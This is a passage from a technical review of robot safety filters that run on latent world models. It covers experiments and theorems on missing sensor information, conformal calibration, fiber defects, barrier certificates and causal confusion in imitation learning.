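The colour-only filter left the pan on the hot plate in 85% of trials. With only 20 trials, the true rate is uncertain (the 95% interval for lifting is 4% to 39%), but the difference from the other two filters is far too large to be due to chance. The filter did intervene, on average before the wax reached the failure threshold, but it lacked a fallback action that helped.

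To measure how much the sensors reveal about safety, Kim and colleagues estimated

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)},$$

the share of the uncertainty about the safety label $Y$ that an observation $X$ removes. The estimate was 0.221 for the colour camera, 0.801 for the thermal camera and 0.853 for both together. These figures are rough, because the final estimate rests on only four test trajectories.

The latents lacked the temperature because the colour camera could not measure it, not because the encoder discarded it. The scores alone can't establish this, since the researchers computed them with a linear probe on the encoder's output. But a colour image shows the wax's temperature only roughly, and only once some of the wax has melted. Training also encouraged the encoder to keep any visible signs of temperature, because the failure classifier's loss trained the whole world model, including the encoder.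 Even when the researchers trained an encoder to help reconstruct thermal images from colour input, it scored only 0.15.

That last encoder belongs to the filter in the bottom row of the table, which lifted the pan every time. The method is a form of privileged supervision, in which a model learns from information that it won't have when it runs. The thermal images can teach the world model that wax gets hotter on the plate and that lifting the pan prevents this, although they can't add anything to what the colour camera records. On predictions 16 steps ahead, the model's safety labels had an $F_1$ score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.943, close to the 0.986 of the model with a thermal camera. Kim and colleagues could not tell whether the improvement came from a better latent or from better predictions of what actions do.

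The filter had learned how to respond to heat but could not measure it, so it intervened earlier than the filter with a thermal camera and at much more varied temperatures. In familiar conditions, this causes some unnecessary interventions. On a hot plate that heats faster than the one in training, the filter might act too late, because it would have to infer the temperature from how wax usually behaves. The experiments did not test this.

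### Rice in an opaque bottle

In a second experiment, an arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. A camera can't show whether the bottle is full until rice spills, but a touch sensor on the gripper gives some indication beforehand. Kim and colleagues compared a world model that used only the camera with one that also used touch.

The two models had similar $F_1$ scores across all test cases (0.988 and 0.991) for predicting whether the next 16 steps would be safe. But when their predictions differed, the model with touch was right about three-quarters of the time. In 50 trials where the arm tilted a full bottle, the camera-only model could represent a spill but gave many of the actual spills a low probability.

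The researchers left both models unchanged and changed the threshold for intervening. The filter in this experiment had no learned safety value. It computed the probability of a spill at each step of the proposed movement and held the arm still if the highest probability was at or above the threshold. The researchers set the threshold with conformal calibration, which uses examples. They chose the sixth-lowest predicted probability among the 50 recorded spills.

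The guarantee comes from ranking a new spill's predicted probability against those of the 50 recorded spills. If the new spill is exchangeable with them, meaning that all orderings of the 51 are equally likely, it is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 51. The filter accepts the movement only if the new spill ranks among the lowest six, which has a chance of at most $6/51\approx 11.8\%$ and so meets the researchers' target of 12%. A bad model makes the filter less useful, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) stresses that guarantees of this kind hold even if the underlying model fits the data very badly.

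| | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the predicted probability of a spill | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Full bottle: robot poured | 14% of 50 trials | 14% of 50 trials |
| Empty bottle: robot poured | 18% of 50 trials | 60% of 50 trials |

Both filters let the robot pour from a full bottle in 7 of 50 trials, close to the target. The camera-only filter had to reject any movement with a predicted risk of 2% or more to achieve this, because six of the recorded spills had predicted risks of about 2% or less. It therefore also stopped most pours from an empty bottle, which were harmless. Calibration made the filter too cautious instead of too optimistic, but the filter still could not distinguish a full bottle from an empty one.

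The argument about ranks also depends on new spills resembling the recorded ones. A heavier grain or a bottle with a wider neck could break this assumption, so the 12% would no longer be guaranteed. Some filters adjust their margin while they run. The one in *When World Models Lie* (2026) widens it when the world model's predictions turn out to be wrong.

### A visible block that the latent left out

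No encoder could have recovered the cue from a single colour image in the wax and rice examples, so they don't show that task-focused training loses information. The maze study by Mootz and colleagues, which supplied the definition of a contaminated fiber, tests this directly. A ball has to reach a goal in a simulated U-shaped maze. In each episode, one extra block stands in one of seven places. The encoders receive two consecutive camera images, in which the block is clearly visible, and the ball's position and velocity as numbers, which contain no information about the block.

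Each action is five pushes on the ball. The researchers label an action a hazard if it makes the ball touch the block or a wall, either during the pushes or while the ball brakes afterwards. Braking is also the fallback action. The data are 3,000 episodes of random actions, and 16.8% of the recorded actions are hazards.

The researchers compared three ways of using these safety labels:

- **Planner latent.** The world model trains without safety labels. A classifier then learns to predict hazards from its latent and the proposed action.
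- **Jointly trained latent.** The same world model also has to predict the safety label during its training, so the label can influence what its encoder keeps.
- **Safety latent.** The world model stays as it was, and a separate encoder trains on the safety labels alone. The planner uses one latent and the filter the other.

The world model, from Toso and colleagues, learns to predict the next latent and to reconstruct the robot's actions. Their theorem guarantees that the latent keeps the directions of the state that actions can reach, but this does not cover the block, because no push moves it. The block changes how the ball moves when they touch, which should favour keeping it in the latent. But the encoder also receives the ball's position and velocity, and in most cases the change in these is probably enough to work out the pushes. In this version of the method, action reconstruction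 also replaces the term that spreads the latents out, so there was little in the loss to make the encoder represent the block. This explanation fits the theory, though the maze study did not test it.

### Counting the safe actions that a filter must refuse

If a safe and an unsafe situation share a latent, a filter that refuses the unsafe one must also refuse the safe one. To measure how often this happens, Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latents and similar actions into cells, because recorded situations almost never share exactly the same latent. A latent's overlap is the fraction of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard.

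Suppose that a data set contains 100 safe actions and 20 hazards in four cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 4 |
| D | 10 | 15 |

The overlap is $(30+20+10)/100=0.60$. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no hazard must refuse B, C and D, which contain 60% of the safe actions. Refusing only these cells is enough to exclude every hazard, so 60% is the minimum. This argument is the paper's entire proof. If a better encoder moved 28 of the safe actions in B into a separate cell without the hazard, the overlap would fall to 0.32.

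The example also shows how sensitive the measure is to a single hazard. Cell B counts in full because of one hazard, but a filter that accepted B would miss only 5% of the hazards while refusing half as many safe actions. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. With 96,000 recorded actions divided into 100 groups of latents and 9 groups of actions, the overlap was 0.96 to 0.97 for the planner latent, 0.94 to 0.96 for the jointly trained latent and 0.44 to 0.46 for the safety latent. With 200 groups of latents, these fell to 0.84–0.86, 0.78–0.81 and 0.37. The safety latent had by far the lowest overlap at every resolution, but the individual numbers mean little by themselves.

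Overlap is more practical to measure than the fiber defect because it needs only recorded actions with labels. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) defines the fiber defect as the largest drop in true safety within a fiber, and measuring it requires access to the true state.

### Six hundred matched scenes

Because the missing cue can't be identified from a high overlap, the researchers tested for the block specifically, using 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair have the same ball position and velocity, the same goal and the same action. Only the position of the block differs, which makes the action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. A filter separates the pair if it refuses the action only in the hazardous scene.

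They trained the same type of classifier on each latent and calibrated it to accept at most 2% of hazards on average.

| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

The filter on the planner latent failed to distinguish the two scenes in any of the 600 pairs. It refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The planner latents for the two scenes were almost identical, which suggests that they lacked information about the block, not just that the classifier was too weak to use it. Moving the block changed the planner latent by about 0.001% of the typical distance between hazard scenes from different pairs, compared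 with 88% for the safety latent.

The safety encoder received the same images, so the block must have been in them. This is the clearest evidence so far in this report that an encoder trained for planning can drop a visible cue that determines whether an action is safe. The block stood somewhere in the maze in every training episode, so it was not rare. The world model was trained for prediction, but the filter then had to use its latent to enforce a constraint on touching the block. This change in use is closest to what the first section calls a changed constraint.

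The result for the jointly trained latent is harder to interpret. Adding the safety label to the training loss made the latent roughly 900 times more sensitive to the block, but the distance between matched scenes was still only about 1% of the typical distance. The other parts of the loss may have outweighed the label. A stronger safety term might have preserved more information about the block, but the paper gives results for only one weighting. The separate safety encoder also had a different architecture, with convolutional layers instead of a transformer and 20 numbers in its latent instead of 192, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

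Information about the block also can't explain all of the difference in refused safe actions. When the researchers gave the same type of classifier the full state, including the block's position, it refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the classifier on the safety latent. With only the ball's position and velocity, it refused 55.6%, far more than on the planner latent, which contains hardly any more information about the block. The refusal rate evidently depends on how easily a classifier can use the information as well as on whether the information is there. At a looser target that let the filters accept 20% of hazards, all three refused about 4% of safe actions.

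These results come from one simulated maze and one kind of world model, with a single training run each for the planner latent and the jointly trained latent. The experiment shows that a trained network can lose a safety cue, but it doesn't measure how common this is in larger models or on real robots.

### How an average hid the missing block

All three filters met the 2% target almost exactly, including the one whose latent did not encode the block. But that filter accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused, more than seven times the target.

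The calibration allows this because it pools all hazards. A filter can predict many collisions with a wall from the ball's position and velocity, and can miss very few of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of hazards are due to the block and that the filter misses 15.3% of these but only 0.3% of the rest. The average is then

$$0.1\times15.3\%+0.9\times0.3\%=1.8\%,$$

which looks like a success. The rarer the dropped hazard is, the less it adds to the average. If the block caused only 1% of hazards, the filter could miss every one of them and still meet a 2% target.

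One answer is to calibrate separately for each kind of hazard. *Mondrian* conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) describes, gives a separate guarantee for each of several groups that don't overlap. If block hazards had their own group, the 2% limit would apply to them too. The designers would need at least 49 recorded block hazards, and they would have to know in advance that the block deserved its own group, so the method gives no separate guarantee for hazards that nobody has thought of.

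Separate calibration would not add information about the block to the latent either. The filter on the planner latent accepted the action in 116 of the 600 hazard scenes, and each time it also accepted the action in the matching safe scene. It could refuse the action in those hazard scenes only with a threshold so low that it also refused it in the safe ones. The result would resemble the rice experiment, where the camera-only filter met its target by stopping most harmless pours.

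### What the filters did to the planner

Finally, the researchers let the planner steer the ball with each filter in place. They ran 150 episodes per filter, and in 109 of them the ball could reach the goal without passing the block. An episode ended at the goal, at the first contact or after 60 actions. The first two rows below give shares of the 109 episodes, and the last two give shares of all 150.

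| | No filter | Full state | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals reached | 72% | 74% | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Stopped without goal or contact | 0% | 22% | 61% | 68% | 22% |
| Contact with a wall | 37% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Contact with the block | 11% | 0% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The filter on the safety latent cut contacts from 48% of episodes to 7%, and the planner still reached as many goals as it did with no filter. The filters on the other two latents roughly halved the number of goals it reached, mostly because they kept braking the ball until time ran out.

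However, the safety latent did worst of the three by number of contacts alone. About 9 of its 150 episodes ended at a wall, compared with one or two for the planner latent and none for the jointly trained latent. Part of the reason may be that a ball that keeps braking has fewer chances to hit anything. The safety latent's filter also used a different classifier in this test, the one trained together with its encoder. Contacts with the block were too few to rank the filters, since 3% and 1% of 150 episodes are about four contacts and one or two.

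The 2% guarantee did not formally cover these runs, because the researchers had calibrated the filters on random actions and a planner that heads for a goal proposes different ones. Such a planner may bring the ball close to walls and corners more often than random pushes do, so hazards that were rare in the calibration data can become common.

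## When does missing information rule out a safety guarantee?

In the maze, a filter stayed within its average limit on accepted hazards even though its latent did not represent the block. Under a stricter guarantee, the robot would be safe whenever a check on the latent succeeds, in every state it can reach. The wax and rice study, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, asked when a latent contains enough for reliable control. Mootz and colleagues answer this question for safety in *Latent Safety Filters*, the paper that introduced the fiber defect. Whether a guarantee is possible depends on how much the missing quantity affects safety and on what happens to that quantity over time.

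### What a latent barrier has to guarantee

Let $h(x)$ measure how safe the physical state $x$ is, with negative values meaning failure. For a cart on a 4-metre track, $h$ could be $1-|p|/2$, where $p$ is the cart's position in metres from the centre. This $h$ is 1 at the centre and 0 at either end.

A barrier function $\phi(z)$ is a score that the robot computes from the latent $z$. The robot's controller has to choose actions for which the world model predicts

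$$\frac{d\phi}{dt}\ge-\alpha\,\phi,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. A high score may fall quickly, but the permitted speed shrinks along with the score, and at zero it may not fall at all. A score that starts at zero or above therefore stays there, provided the model is right.

A filter of this kind changes a proposed action only as much as needed to satisfy the inequality, instead of switching to a fallback. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) raised the share of runs on a real robot arm that were both safe and successful from 38% with a switching filter to 80%. They assumed that the robot's observations alone are enough to recognise a failure.

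Keeping $\phi$ above zero says nothing about $h$ by itself. Mootz and colleagues say that $\phi$ certifies safety only if

$$\phi(E(x))\le h(x)$$

for every state $x$ that the robot can reach. Here $E(x)$ covers the whole path from the physical state to the latent, including the sensors. If the condition holds, a score of zero or more implies that $h$ is also zero or more. All states in a fiber have the same score, so the score can be no higher than the lowest value of $h$ among the reachable states in that fiber.

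An earlier guarantee dealt with errors in the world model. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, let $\gamma$ be the largest gap between the latent's true rate of change and the rate that the model predicts. If $L$ is the steepest slope of $\phi$, the true score can fall faster than the model predicts by up to $L\gamma$. It may then drop below zero, but no further than

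$$-\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha}.$$

At that value the controller has to make the predicted score rise at a rate of at least $L\gamma$, which cancels the error.

Lutkus and colleagues applied this to two simulated vehicles that had to stay at least 4.5 units apart. The full state has six numbers, a position and a heading for each vehicle. Their hand-designed encoder keeps three of them, the relative position (two coordinates) and the heading of the controlled vehicle. A disturbance missing from the model pushes the vehicles together at a speed of up to 1. With $\alpha=2$ and $L=1$ the margin is 0.5, so they placed the barrier's zero at a distance of 5. If the distance shrinks to 4.5, the score is $-0.5$, and the controller must aim to increase the distance at a speed of at least 1, enough to cancel the disturbance. In the simulation, the controlled vehicle reached its goal and kept the required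 distance.

This encoder drops half of the state, but the latent keeps the distance, which is all that safety depends on. For other encoders, Lutkus and colleagues allow only latents that no unsafe state maps to. The theorem then remains correct, but it doesn't show how much the missing information restricts the robot, and the set of allowed latents can be empty.

### Identical latents, different outcomes

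Mootz and colleagues construct a system with two variables in which that happens:

$$\dot x_1=c\,x_2+u,\qquad \dot x_2=-a\,x_2+b\,x_1,\qquad h=1-x_1-\ell x_2.$$

A dot means a rate of change, $u$ is the robot's action, and $\ell>0$ sets how much $x_2$ reduces safety. For example, $x_1$ could be the position of a robot next to a chemical tank, and $x_2$ could be the tank's temperature above normal. The encoder keeps only the position, so $z=x_1$, and each fiber contains all the states with the same position, whatever the temperature.

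Now let $c=0$, so that the temperature has no effect on the robot's position, and let $a$ be negative, so that any excess heat grows on its own. The robot stays at $x_1=0$ and does nothing. In one run the temperature is exactly normal, and in another it starts 0.01 above normal. With $a=-0.5$ and $\ell=0.5$, the two runs develop as follows.

| Time | Latent in both runs | Action in both runs | $h$, normal start | $h$, slightly warm start |
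|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.02 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −8.04 |

To certify safety, the score at $z=0$ must be no higher than $h$ at every moment of the warm run. But $h$ eventually falls below any fixed number, so no function of the latent can certify safety, however the designer trains it.

A monitor that receives only latents and actions cannot distinguish the same pair of runs. Its inputs are identical throughout both, so it raises an alarm in both or in neither, however long its memory. Checking the world model's predictions doesn't help either, because the latent changes at exactly the rate $u$, so a model that leaves out the temperature makes no errors. The function $1-z$ satisfies the barrier inequality for every $\alpha$ and stays at 1 while the tank overheats. This doesn't contradict Lutkus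 and colleagues' theorem, because every latent in this system belongs to some unsafe state, and the theorem excludes such latents.

The impossibility result needs three properties at once: the temperature is invisible in the latent, it grows by itself, and it lowers safety without limit. Changing any one of them removes the impossibility:

- **The temperature affects the latent.** If $c$ is not zero, a robot can work out the temperature from the history of its latents and actions, as $x_2=(\dot z-u)/c$. A weak effect gives a poor estimate, though. With $c=0.01$, an error of 0.001 in the latent's rate of change becomes an error of 0.1 in the temperature.
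- **The temperature settles.** If $a$ is positive and the robot's position stays within limits, the temperature does too, and the designer can allow for the worst case.
- **The harm levels off.** Mootz and colleagues replace $\ell x_2$ in $h$ with $\ell\tanh(x_2)$, which never exceeds $\ell$. The score $1-z-\ell$ then certifies safety, although the temperature still grows unseen.

A safety filter can also fail even when it has full information about the state, if the actions that keep one quantity within its limits make another grow. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) gives conditions under which the whole state stays bounded. The robot in the tank example does nothing, so its actions can't have caused the failure there.

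The impossibility applies only to what the robot computes from this latent. A second encoder could extract the temperature from a camera image that showed a thermometer on the tank, but if no sensor records the temperature, the limit applies to every possible encoder. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves a similar limit for checks on sensor data. In its linear example, no amount of probing can distinguish two states if no permitted action reveals their difference to the sensors.

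That paper also points out that such systems can still operate safely. Designers may be able to show in advance that the system cannot reach the dangerous states, or the robot can restrict itself to actions that are safe in both states. For the tank, a time limit would be enough. If the initial excess is at most 0.01 and the robot shuts the process down after 10 time units, $h$ never falls below 0.26. For this guarantee, the designers need knowledge about the tank's starting temperature and heating rate from a source other than the latent.

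*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) calculates an upper limit on the expected reward that any policy can earn with a given sensor, based on how much task-relevant information the sensor provides. A rare hazard barely lowers this average, so a sensor that misses the hazard could still have a high limit even if no certificate exists.

### The margin for a hidden quantity that settles

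If the missing quantity can't grow without limit, a guarantee is possible at a price. To state the price, one picks a reference state $x_z$ in each fiber, such as the state with a normal temperature. The fiber defect is the largest drop in true safety from there to any other reachable state in the fiber:

$$D(z)=\sup_{x}\,\big[h(x_z)-h(x)\big].$$

The designer must also make sure that the score does not exceed the true safety of the reference state, $\phi(z)\le h(x_z)$. Mootz and colleagues then prove that at every time

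$$h(x)\;\ge\;\phi(z)-D(z)\;\ge\;-\Big(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha}+\bar D\Big),$$

where $\bar D$ is the largest defect of any reachable fiber. The proof combines two facts. By Lutkus and colleagues' argument, the score stays above $-L\gamma/\alpha$. The reference state is at least as safe as the score indicates, and the actual state can be less safe than the reference state by at most $D(z)$.

The right-hand side is negative, so the theorem limits how far the robot can go into the unsafe region but does not guarantee that it stays out. To guarantee that, the filter has to enforce a stricter barrier, with both margins subtracted from the score. The designer must check that the stricter barrier still satisfies the inequality, because the controller may not be able to keep the robot inside the smaller region.

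Mootz and colleagues work through the two-variable system with $b=1$, $\ell=0.5$, $c=0$ and no action. The robot stays at $x_1=0.5$, and the temperature starts anywhere between $-0.5$ and 0.8. The score is $1-z=0.5$. If $a=0.8$, the temperature settles at $0.5/0.8=0.625$, so it never exceeds its highest starting value, 0.8. The defect is $0.5\times0.8=0.4$, which leaves a guaranteed safety of $0.5-0.4=0.1$. The bound is exact here because a run that starts at 0.8 has a true safety of 0.1 at the start.

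With smaller values of $a$, the tank loses heat more slowly and settles at a higher temperature. The other rows of this table follow from the paper's formula.

| $a$ | Upper limit of $x_2$ | Fiber defect | Latent barrier | Guaranteed safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| 0 or less | none | infinite | 0.5 | none |

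The latent barrier is the same in every row, which matters when the dynamics change in a new situation. If designers calculate the guarantee for a well-ventilated building with $a=0.8$ and the robot then moves to a building where $a$ is only 0.25, its latents, barrier and prediction errors don't change, but true safety can fall to nearly $-0.5$. The guarantee holds only for the range of $a$ that the designers allowed for.

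The fiber defect also depends on the constraint and on which states the robot can reach. A new rule about the tank could change $h$ and raise the defect from zero to a large value, even if the encoder and latents stay the same.

For more complicated systems, calculating the worst state in each fiber may be impractical. Mootz and colleagues therefore give a general bound for hidden dynamics that contract, meaning that any two hidden values with the same latent move towards each other at a rate of at least $a$. Suppose the hidden quantity starts within a distance $V_0$ of zero, outside influences push it at a rate of at most $\kappa$, and one unit of it changes $h$ by at most $L_V$. It then never gets further from zero than $V_0+\kappa/a$, and since two states in a fiber may lie on opposite sides of zero,

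$$\bar D\le 2L_V\Big(V_0+\frac{\kappa}{a}\Big).$$

For the tank with $a=0.8$, this gives $2\times0.5\times(0.8+0.625)=1.425$, more than three times the true defect of 0.4. A designer who knew only this bound would know that the defect was finite, but could not guarantee safety with a score of 0.5.

A finite margin can be too large to be useful even when it is exact. Suppose the kitchen robot's bowl melts above 120°C, takes on the hob's temperature at once, and $h$ is 120 minus that temperature while the bowl is on the hob. The hob is at 20°C when cold and 300°C when hot. It cools by itself, so its heat is a hidden quantity that settles. If the latent lacks the heat, a bowl on the hob has a true safety of either 100 or $-180$, and the defect is 280. With this latent, the robot can guarantee safety only by never putting the bowl on the hob, even when the hob is cold. While the arm holds the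 bowl well away from the hob, the heat doesn't affect $h$, so the defect is zero even though the latent lacks the heat.

If safety is a yes-or-no label, the defect reaches its maximum of 1 when even one fiber contains both a safe and an unsafe state. Two encoders could then have the same defect even if one confuses such states much more often than the other. Mootz and colleagues therefore measured the overlap instead of the defect in their maze study.

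This margin is different from an allowance for measurement error. *From Points to Sets* (2026) presents a method for robots that know their state only approximately. The method passes a set of possible states through the encoder and uses the worst barrier value. In simulation, a drone with a hanging load got through a gate without a collision in all five attempts, compared with one of five when the check used a single estimated state. The single-state check wrongly indicated safety in 4.1% of evaluations. More accurate measurements shrink the set of possible states but, as Mootz and colleagues point out, they don't shrink a fiber, because the encoder determines which states share a latent.

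### A test for linear systems

For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues give a test that separates the possible cases from the impossible ones. Write the system and its latent as

$$\dot x=Ax+Bu,\qquad z=Cx.$$

Two states that always produce the same latents receive the same actions, so their difference $d$ follows $\dot d=Ad$ under any policy, as in the proof by Toso and colleagues. The difference never appears in the latents if $Cd$, $CAd$, $CA^2d$ and so on are all zero. Some of these hidden differences shrink over time and others grow.

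Let $h(x)=w^\top x$ plus a constant, so that the vector $w$ contains the effect of each variable on safety. Mootz and colleagues call $h$ *safety-detectable* if

$$w^\top d=0\quad\text{for every hidden difference } d \text{ that grows.}$$

If the test succeeds, the fiber defect is finite, and every barrier that meets the theorem's conditions gives a guarantee with a finite margin. If it fails, no continuous function of the latent certifies safety. Adding a tiny difference $d$ that grows over time to the starting state of one run, or subtracting it, produces two new runs with the same latents as the original. But $h$ rises in one new run and falls in the other, and the gap grows without limit.

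In the two-variable system, $C=(1\;\;0)$ and $CA=(0\;\;c)$. If $c$ is not zero, the latent's motion reveals the temperature, so no differences are hidden. If $c=0$, every difference in temperature is hidden, and these differences grow if $a$ is negative. The temperature's entry in $w$ is $-\ell$, so in this case the test fails unless temperature has no effect on safety.

Mootz and colleagues' proof assumes that the visible part of the state and the starting states both stay within limits. It excludes hidden modes that neither grow nor shrink on their own, because a steady input can make them drift indefinitely. The part showing that a guarantee is impossible also requires the possible starting states to include a small region around the start of a run whose safety doesn't increase without limit.

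This test is less demanding than the condition Toso and colleagues proved for stabilising a system, because it allows a growing mode to be invisible as long as safety doesn't depend on it. They also showed that common training methods can lose such modes. A designer can run the test before training any policy or barrier, but it requires the matrices $A$ and $C$, which nobody has for a robot that learns from camera images.

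### Sixty cart-pole encoders

In their main experiments, Mootz and colleagues simulated a cart that balances a pole while moving along the track described above. They began with a hand-made encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on the force on the cart but not on the cart's position or speed, so a controller can balance the pole using only these two values.

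They ran it twice with the pole at the same initial angle. In one run the cart started at rest in the centre, and in the other it started 1.5 metres from the centre, moving outwards at 0.5 metres per second. The latents and prediction errors were identical throughout. The first cart crossed one end of the track after 9.0 seconds, and the second crossed the other end after 1.8 seconds. No certificate exists for this encoder, because a cart with its pole upright can keep rolling for ever without changing the latent.

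The researchers then trained 60 small neural encoders to compress the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and its rate of change into two numbers, called the latent. All of them learned from 40 recorded runs of an expert controller, with a loss that rewarded predicting how the latent changes and imitating the expert's actions. For half of the encoders, the loss also included a safety readout, a term that required a linear function of the latent to give the cart's position.

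To apply the theorem, the researchers built a barrier from each encoder's best linear estimate of the cart's position and lowered it until it no longer overstated safety in any recorded state. They call the bound non-vacuous if the highest possible score exceeds the sum of the two margins, which means the theorem could guarantee safety in some region.

| | Without safety readout | With safety readout |
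|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the cart's position (root mean square) | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Average model error $\gamma$ (range) | 0.96 (0.23 to 2.27) | 1.29 (0.38 to 3.49) |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders whose controller kept the cart on the track | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Encoders with a non-vacuous bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Both groups imitated the expert equally well. The model error, the only margin that Lutkus and colleagues calculate, did not distinguish the encoders that had a usable bound, because its ranges overlapped between the groups and its average was higher for the encoders with the readout. The groups' estimated defects did not overlap. Since $h$ never exceeds 1, a defect of 0.803 removes most of the available safety before the model-error margin is subtracted.

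A safety guarantee has to cover even rare pairs of states that have nearly the same latent but very different cart positions, and an average error can hide such pairs. A linear readout of position from the ordinary latents was typically wrong by only 14 centimetres, which might satisfy someone checking the encoder with a probe. But the worst pairs of recorded states had nearly the same latent with one cart near the centre and the other about 1.5 metres away.

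The finding that 29 of the 30 encoders with the readout had a non-vacuous bound depends partly on the researchers' choice of $\alpha=4$, because a higher $\alpha$ reduces the model-error margin $L\gamma/\alpha$. Only 3 of the 30 had such a bound at $\alpha=1$, compared with 19 at $\alpha=2$ and all 30 at $\alpha=8$. None of the ordinary encoders had one at any of these values. Even a non-vacuous bound may cover only part of the track. Combining the readout encoders' average model-error margin at $\alpha=4$ (0.345) with their median defect (0.032) would leave a region of at most about 1.25 metres on either side of the centre.

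Of the 60 encoders, 59 kept the cart on the track in every test run, so the comparison concerns what the theorem can certify and gives no evidence that encoders with a readout prevent more accidents. An ordinary encoder may produce a safe controller that nobody can prove safe from its latent. The one exception was an ordinary encoder, and it illustrates the risk. When the researchers set its barrier using the four test runs that stayed on the track, the score was still 0.26 when the cart reached the end of the track in the fifth.

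The estimates also do not prove that a safety guarantee holds for the encoders with a readout. Mootz and colleagues calculated the defect from recorded states, partly by comparing states with similar latents and partly by searching along fibers for less safe states, and they warn that both methods can overestimate or underestimate it. They also counted some of the variation in safety twice, once when they lowered the barrier and again in the defect, so the bound may be stricter than necessary. They did not build a filter. Their encoders received the true physical state instead of images, and the safety readout needed the cart's true position during training, so they had to know in advance which quantity safety would depend on.

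## Does discarding information help or harm generalisation?

In the tank and the maze, robots became unsafe or overcautious because they lacked information. Extra information can also do harm, because an agent may rely on a detail that stops being predictive when conditions change. In many experiments, agents coped better with new situations after such details were removed. How far these results apply to safety depends on what changed at test time, whether the removed detail stayed irrelevant after the change, and whether the researchers measured harm or only task success.

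### A driver that did worse with more information

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to train a robot from demonstrations, trains a network to predict an expert's action from each recorded observation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the main weakness of behavioural cloning with an imagined car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, but if the dashboard is masked, it has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

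The faulty rule, braking whenever the light is on, does very well on recordings. Suppose 1,000 frames contain ten periods of braking, each 20 frames long, and the light always shows the action in the previous frame. The rule is wrong only when braking starts or stops, so it is right in 98% of frames, but it misses the start of all ten periods. On the road, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that follows this rule never starts braking.

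To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observations in several standard control tasks. In three Atari games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Agents without this information approached the expert's score as they were given more demonstrations, while agents with it needed many more demonstrations or never came close. In Pong, the agent that could see the previous action was better at predicting the expert's actions in unseen demonstrations but played worse.

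They also cite Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies on overhead images from the game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

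This is unusually direct evidence that removing an input can make a robot safer, because it is based on collision counts. However, the results vary widely, and Wang and colleagues did not establish why including the history made driving worse. De Haan and colleagues interpret the effect as causal confusion, and the pattern of better prediction and worse driving fits that interpretation well.

This result is consistent with the Tempe crash because the two cases involved different kinds of history. Wang and colleagues removed the car's own past positions, which reveal what the driver was just doing and so make it easy for a model to copy that behaviour. Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's past positions, which hid the pedestrian's direction of travel. A designer who removed all history to prevent copying would also hide where other people were heading, as Uber's software did.

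To find out which inputs to remove, de Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any subset of them. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ subsets, each described by a mask $G$ of zeros and ones, and the policy is

$$\pi_G(X)=f\big([X\odot G,\;G]\big),$$

where $X\odot G$ sets the masked inputs to zero. They then choose a mask either by running policies with different masks and comparing returns, or by asking the expert what to do in states where the masks disagree most. Both provide information that the recordings lack. For safety, the first has an obvious drawback, since some trial runs use bad masks. A warning cue also gets no credit if its hazard never occurs during the trials.

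Later methods avoid some of these drawbacks. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with copying of the previous action, but needs no trial runs. Its experiments also use more realistic settings than those of de Haan and colleagues, who added the misleading input themselves. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues choose which inputs to mask by varying the state in which a demonstration starts. They prove, under certain assumptions, that their algorithm never masks an input that influences the expert's actions. They applied it to CartPole and a simple reaching task.

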